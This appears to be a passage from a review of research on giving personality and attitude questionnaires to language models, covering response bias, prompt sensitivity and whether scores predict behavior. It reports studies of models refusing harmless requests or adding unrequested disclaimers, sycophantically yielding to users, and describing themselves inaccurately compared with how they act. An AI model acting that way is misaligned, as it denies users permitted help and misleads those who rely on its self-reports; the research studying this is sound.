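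Salecha and colleagues think the models respond to signs of being evaluated. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey more than 90% of the time, but this only shows that they could recognize one. Better evidence is that telling GPT-4 it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its answers to a single item about as much as presenting five items together. Agree bias explains at most part of the effect. The shift fell to 0.54 standard deviations when the researchers reworded every item to be reverse-keyed, and was 1.15 when they worded every item in the forward direction.

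A different response bias may affect questionnaires about feelings. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects ranging from personality and values to anxiety and inner speech. They computed one score per questionnaire. The weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the next dimension for only 12.0%. This is further evidence that the traits merge in models, as Zierahn and colleagues found in their study of 244 models.

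Part of the dimension seems to be how readily a model claims to have an inner life. Models at one end tended to endorse statements about subjective states and bodily sensations. A model that denies ever feeling dizzy or trembling will look free of anxiety, even if it denies having any sensations at all. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less with each other on many of these items. A score that emphasized the items where disagreement fell correlated at 0.86 with the dimension.

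The researchers also had three psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis, rate the meaning of 300 items. Items about inner life tended to go with one end of the dimension (a standardized coefficient of 0.23) and socially desirable items with the other (−0.41). Together, the six properties the students rated explained only 22.1% of the differences in how strongly items were related to the dimension, so the interpretation is partial. Response bias may account for some of the rest, since keying was not among the six properties. The answers also do not show that any model has the experiences it claims.

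### Changes in the prompt

Some changes in scores have nothing to do with what the items mean. When Song and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, GPT-NeoX-20B's neuroticism score dropped from 3.60 to 2.38. The two scores are almost equally far from 3, on opposite sides, as they would be if the model had kept choosing the same letter. Either score could pass for a person's, because agreeing raises the score on some items and lowers it on others. When the researchers removed the letters, the order of the options stopped mattering, but only because the models now gave nearly the same answer to every statement. Four of the five always chose "Very Accurate", wherever it appeared in the list.

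In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested smaller prompt changes on 693 yes-or-no questions from 39 psychological instruments. BLOOMZ-7B1, an open model, always gave a valid answer, but when a single space replaced the line break after the final colon, it kept only 48% of its answers, about what a coin toss would give. GPT-4 kept 93% after the same change and 88% when a question mark replaced the colon.

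Reversing the meaning of a statement was a harder test, since a consistent respondent should switch from yes to no. Ten of the 15 models compared switched their answers about as often as chance would predict, or less often. A model that says yes to everything would fail this test completely, even though it would pass a test of option order perfectly. Only Flan-T5-XL, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 60% consistency on all the checks, which covered option order, answer labels and two kinds of negation. Persona prompts did not help, and even "You are a normal person" lowered consistency under negation on average.

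These were small or early models, but newer ones remain sensitive to the prompt. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) shuffled the questions of the BFI and a test of dark traits into 250 orders, keeping earlier questions and answers in the conversation. Even at a temperature of 0, models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale in their answers to individual questions. Larger models varied less, perhaps partly because their scores were closer to the ends of the scale, where scores have less room to vary.

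A BFI scale averages about nine items, so if the items shift independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 per item becomes about 0.1 for the trait score. Averaging does not help if a new order moves all the items in the same direction.

Measures that might have made the answers more consistent often failed to. Letting models reason before answering generally made their answers more variable, including those of Claude and DeepSeek models. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model justifies its answers differently on different runs, which leads to different ratings. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made answers more variable for the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and less variable for the four larger ones. Rewriting items to suit language models, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", left the answers about as variable as before.

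A model's self-description can stay stable over a long conversation even as its behavior changes. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that models with an assigned persona changed their self-ratings by at most 0.20 points on average between the sixth and eighteenth turns. Over the same turns, observers' ratings of the models with the most intense personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points.

### Stable profiles and what they identify

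Other researchers find that models answer in stable and distinctive ways. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, a review of this literature, calls this the most robust finding across studies. The most detailed evidence comes from Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine models seven questionnaires five times each in Chinese and in English. A model's answers on different runs resembled each other much more than they resembled another model's answers. A classifier trained on the other runs identified which model had produced a set of item answers about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. When it was trained on one language and tested on the other, its best accuracy was 78% or 73%, depending on which language it was trained on.

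Tosato and colleagues changed the order and wording of the questions, while Shao and colleagues repeated the same prompts in the same order and sent each item separately, so their findings do not contradict each other. When Shao and colleagues tried a second version of the instructions, the answers from two GPT-5.4 models changed little and those from other models changed more. They collected the two sets of answers about two months apart, so updates to the models may explain some of the difference.

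A stable response bias would identify a model just as well as stable traits would, and Meyer and colleagues found that biases are stable within an inventory. Shao and colleagues could identify models 67% to 78% of the time by looking at which items they had failed to answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.8% of items without a valid answer after up to five attempts, compared with 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These results rule out that the answers are mere noise. Shao and colleagues describe behavioral signatures and do not attribute human traits to the models.

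### Designing the bias out

The MMPI-2's scale for inconsistent answering can flag bad profiles but can't correct them. Vasiliuk and colleagues found that results were untrustworthy for models that scored above 80 on it, the usual cutoff for people. Meyer and colleagues recommend fully balanced instruments or a statistical model that estimates the bias, but many existing tests have few reverse-keyed items, and writing new ones takes work.

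They also propose an easier remedy that nobody has tested. Researchers would keep the wording of the items but reverse the answer scale on half of them, so that 5 means "agree" for some items and "disagree" for others. A model that leans toward high numbers would then raise its score on one half and lower it on the other. Reversing the scale on every item would not work, because the bias would still push all the answers in the same direction.

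The remedy should cancel a model's preference for a number or position, but it would not cancel a preference for the words of an answer. Four models, for example, chose "Very Accurate" wherever it appeared. Social desirability bias would also remain, since a model can pick the flattering answer whatever its number.

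## Do the scores predict behavior, and what traits can they support?

A personality questionnaire could be useful even if its items do not group in models as they do in people. For example, if models with high agreeableness scores gave in more often to users who were wrong, a developer could screen a new model with 44 questions before running thousands of test conversations. Prediction also bears on whether a score describes a trait at all, because it is hard to say what tendency a score describes if it has no connection with behavior.

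Researchers test whether scores predict behavior in two ways. Some compare models to see whether those with higher scores on a trait show more of the related behavior. Others study one model to see whether its behavior changes along with its answers, or whether the traits it rates itself highest on are also the ones it shows most.

### Answers and actions

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025, published at ICML 2026), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models two questionnaires, the BFI and one about self-control, and four tasks from psychology. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. In a test of implicit bias, it matched names typical of different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad". The honesty task checked whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy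 and stayed the same when it reviewed its answer. The last task measured sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, by asking the model to answer moral dilemmas again after it read that the user disagreed with its first answers.

Research on people gives an expected direction for most links between traits and tasks. For example, extraverted people tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. Some larger models did better. The share of links with the expected direction, significant or not, was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3's share was clearly above chance. If the directions were random and independent across all 12 models, at least one model would score that high about a quarter of the time.

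This analysis relied on differences within each model across system prompts, temperatures and repeated runs. Such differences tend to be small in instruction-tuned models, which leaves little for a score to predict. Persona prompts are a stronger test because they create much larger differences. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, then measured how well they could detect this instruction from the models' answers and actions. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received the instruction by about 52 (a logistic regression coefficient of 3.95). The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03). Results varied somewhat with the style of the persona prompt, and the largest coefficient for sycophancy was 0.32, so some personas may have had a small effect. A persona with strong self-control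 likewise changed the models' answers but not the risks they took in the card game. Serapio-García and colleagues found that persona prompts do affect the social media posts models write, but writing an agreeable post resembles describing oneself as agreeable more than giving in to a user does.

Card games and word matching are unlike most of what people ask of chatbots. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, an advice columnist or strangers on Reddit. Each question came with five possible replies. A group of 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking, and a reply counted as agreeable, for instance, if these ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with the raters' agreeableness. The researchers then computed how likely each of eight open models was to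 produce the replies for a given trait c:

score(c) = average over questions of [average over replies for c of log P(reply | question)]

The researchers used the scores to rank the five traits within each model and compared this ranking with the one from the BFI. They did the same for ten basic values, such as power and hedonism. Long and short questionnaires on the same subject agreed well, with average correlations of 0.77 for traits and 0.74 for values. Correlations between the replies and the questionnaires were much lower, at 0.26 and 0.11 for traits and about 0.3 for values. A ranking of five traits is coarse, and the results for single models ran from −0.80 to 0.90, so only the averages offer much evidence.

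People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the replies were relevant to the traits. A more serious concern is that the method scores ready-made replies instead of what a model would write, and longer replies are automatically less probable. However, correcting for length did not remove the gap. Song, Choi and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how obvious questionnaire items make the trait they measure. When they reworded the items to make the trait less obvious, models answered items on the same trait less consistently.

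For some attitudes, the scores even correlate negatively with the behavior they should predict. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, which work like personality tests. The scores were related to each other much as they are in people. Sexism and racism, for example, correlated at 0.47. The models, except one that was dropped for not following the instructions, then wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighborhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. The scores correlated weakly or negatively with behavior. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to show more bias in the task.

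Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but wrote letters that praised women for being warm and generous, a stereotype that can count against applicants for senior jobs. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training but requests for letters don't. They used only one task per questionnaire, and counting stereotypical words captures only one kind of sexism. Still, the scores would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for these tasks.

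The mismatch persists when the behavior closely resembles the item. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares models' ratings of statements with their choices in scenarios based on the same statements. Within single models, the relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits higher ratings went with less of the behavior.

### Asking about a specific act

The main reply to these results is *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), written largely by the researchers behind *The Personality Illusion*. It points out that broad traits predict single acts weakly in people too. The correlations rarely exceed 0.20, so a trait usually explains no more than about 4% of the variation in an act. Knowing how much someone enjoys company, for example, barely helps predict whether they will turn over a ninth card. People's stated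 intentions about a specific act predict it better, with a correlation of about 0.47.

The researchers therefore wrote questions based on the theory of planned behavior. According to this theory, people form an intention from their attitude to an act, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control over it, and the intention leads to the act. Each question names the act and its setting. For instance, the researchers asked whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in this card game. Eleven models answered such questions and performed the same four kinds of task, with the questions and task either in one conversation or in two separate ones. The table shows the average within-model correlation between answers and behavior. The last column shows how well behavior matched between the two arrangements.

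| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 for honesty, sycophancy and the card game, close to the human figure. The best Big Five correlations on these three tasks were only 0.06 to 0.07. Of the 88 correlations across models, tasks and traits, three were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and only one of those was in the expected direction. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for neuroticism and the card game ran from −0.10 to 0.15, so the study cannot establish that the Big Five predict single acts much worse in models than in people.

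The 0.40 average excludes the implicit bias task, and including it lowers the average to 0.25. On that task, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues had reason to treat the task separately, because their theory covers deliberate acts and people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But for a developer who wants to predict behavior, the result is still a failure.

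Separate conversations are the more realistic test, since a deployed model does not normally have its questionnaire answers in its context. In that test, most of the correlation for honesty remained, but the correlation for sycophancy disappeared. The models described themselves fairly similarly in both setups (a correlation of 0.59 for sycophancy), but behaved differently without the questionnaire in context. Asking a model about a policy apparently prompts it to adopt that policy. This may also explain part of the advantage over the Big Five, whose items do not mention a policy for the task.

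Only two of the 11 models kept a positive correlation between self-descriptions and behavior across conversations. The correlation fell slightly for Claude 4.5 Haiku, from 0.75 to 0.65, and rose for Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.38 to 0.66. It dropped from 0.72 to −0.14 for Qwen 235B, the best performer in the earlier study. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more stable but did not restore the correlation in any model. Specific questions can therefore predict behavior, but a developer would have to check them for each model and each behavior, which would take up much of the effort saved by using them.

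### A questionnaire written for models

The weakness of single acts as a test also has a remedy, which is to average over many of them. If a trait correlates at r with each of k acts, and the acts have nothing else in common, its correlation with their average is

r√k / √[1 + (k − 1)r²]

If a trait has a correlation of 0.20 with each of 12 acts, and the acts are otherwise unrelated, its correlation with their average is 0.58. So a broad trait could predict a model's average behavior quite well even if it barely predicts a single response.

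In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) averaged over responses in this way and also addressed the objection that human traits may be the wrong ones to measure in a model. The study used 300 new items about habits in which models differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times. Their answers formed five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution about ambiguous requests), boldness and verbosity. Each factor had an alpha of at least 0.93, and the same five emerged from both halves of the data, but the confirmatory fit was poor (CFI = 0.65).

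The models also responded to 20 ordinary requests, five times each. 151 people rated 300 of the responses, about 12 per model, and three language models rated all 2,500. The self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings were noisy, so even perfect self-reports could have correlated with them at only about 0.55 to 0.78. But the human ratings correlated at 0.51 with the language models' ratings, so there were real differences in behavior to predict.

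People rated guardedness most consistently, but their ratings had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-reports. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports scored it as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it much more guarded. The correlation was higher for verbosity, at 0.40, but Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. The verbosity score also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

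Human vocabulary is therefore only part of the problem. The questionnaire also included items that described a scenario and offered four responses. The models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on rating-scale items about the same habits (a correlation of −0.07), so even two kinds of self-report did not match. The results also depended on who the judges were. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. Using the automated ratings alone would have made this part of the questionnaire appear to work.

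### Inferring dispositions from many judgments

A researcher can also look for stable differences between models without asking the models to describe themselves. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting a word is, how moral, or how strongly associated with men or women. With five repetitions, this gave 74.9 million ratings. The researchers divided each rating into five parts:

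yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here y is model j's rating of word i on run k, and μ is the overall average. The term τ is the part of the word's rating that the models share, β is the model's response bias, ι is the model's departure from the others on that particular word, and ε is noise. If a model rates every word a point higher than other models do, the difference is part of β, but if it repeatedly rates "nurse" as more feminine than others do and "pilot" as less so, the difference is part of ι.

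This last term accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average. Its share ranged from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for the word's association with a gender. In simulated data without such differences, the term accounted for less than 0.04%. The departures also formed a pattern across scales. A model's departures on 13 scales predicted its departures on the remaining one 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as other models' departures did.

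Models therefore differ in more than response bias and noise, even though bias dominates their questionnaire scores in the study by Meyer and colleagues, which Wulff co-wrote. Researchers have a much better chance of separating these differences from bias with thousands of words than with the dozen items of a typical scale. It is less clear whether the differences amount to traits, because Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist when the words appear in context and whether they predict behavior.

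### Can a model have a trait?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should develop new tests for AI instead of using human ones. They call it an "ontological error" to read scores on human tests as human-like traits, and compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot had died. Even if the test items were related to the traits in models as they are in people, the traits themselves might not apply to models, because they summarize the behavior of beings with bodies and social lives.

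They add that in many studies, almost no result would have counted against the claim that models have personalities. Human averages on the Big Five lie between about 2.9 and 3.7 in one large sample, so a model that gives every item the same number looks human on a balanced scale. If a model's scores are unusual, the researcher can say it has an unusual personality. A convincing study needs a prediction that would probably fail if the model lacked the trait.

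These arguments show that researchers need new evidence before they interpret the scores, which is a weaker conclusion than the phrase "ontological error" suggests. We know that a robot arm has no pulse, but researchers disagree about whether a model has anything like a personality. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept that nobody can prove models lack one.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, start from the definition of personality instead. They list six features that psychologists commonly ascribe to traits and review the evidence for each in language models:

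| Feature of a human trait | Evidence in language models |
|---|---|
| Internal to the individual | Mixed; coherent answers may only reproduce patterns in the training text |
| Stable over time | Too little evidence, with conflicting results |
| Consistent across situations | Mostly negative; scores change with the prompt, the persona and the conversation partner |
| Different between individuals | Limited; most models share a socially desirable profile |
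| Influences behavior | Mixed; some studies found that personas changed risk-taking or moral choices |
| Useful as a summary of behavior | Negative; items such as "I am the life of the party" do not apply |

They conclude that models do not fully meet any of the six criteria. Fully meeting them is a demanding standard, and the shortfalls do not all count equally against traits. Missing evidence on stability over time, for example, does not show that models are unstable. The word ratings, which appeared a month later, suggest that models differ from each other more than their questionnaire profiles do. Most of the evidence also comes from Big Five tests. The Big Five failed to appear among the Tsimane, and nobody inferred that they had no personalities, so a poor result for models may reflect the test.

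Models may still have stable dispositions of their own kind. A disposition here means a tendency to do a certain thing under certain conditions, which requires neither feelings nor a human pattern of traits. The studies with the strongest evidence against self-reports also contain some evidence for such dispositions. People could tell guarded models from less guarded ones, though the models' self-descriptions did not match. In the implicit-bias task, models behaved almost the same way from one conversation to the next, but contrary to their stated intentions. Human questionnaires missed or misdescribed these tendencies, so a questionnaire score cannot establish or rule out a disposition.

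Zierahn and colleagues accept that models may have stable characteristics of this kind, and suggest candidates such as how strictly a model follows instructions, its writing style and how readily it adapts to a user. Researchers would still have to decide what each characteristic belongs to. If a new system prompt changes how guarded a model is, that tendency may belong to the model and prompt together, and testing the model alone would not measure it.
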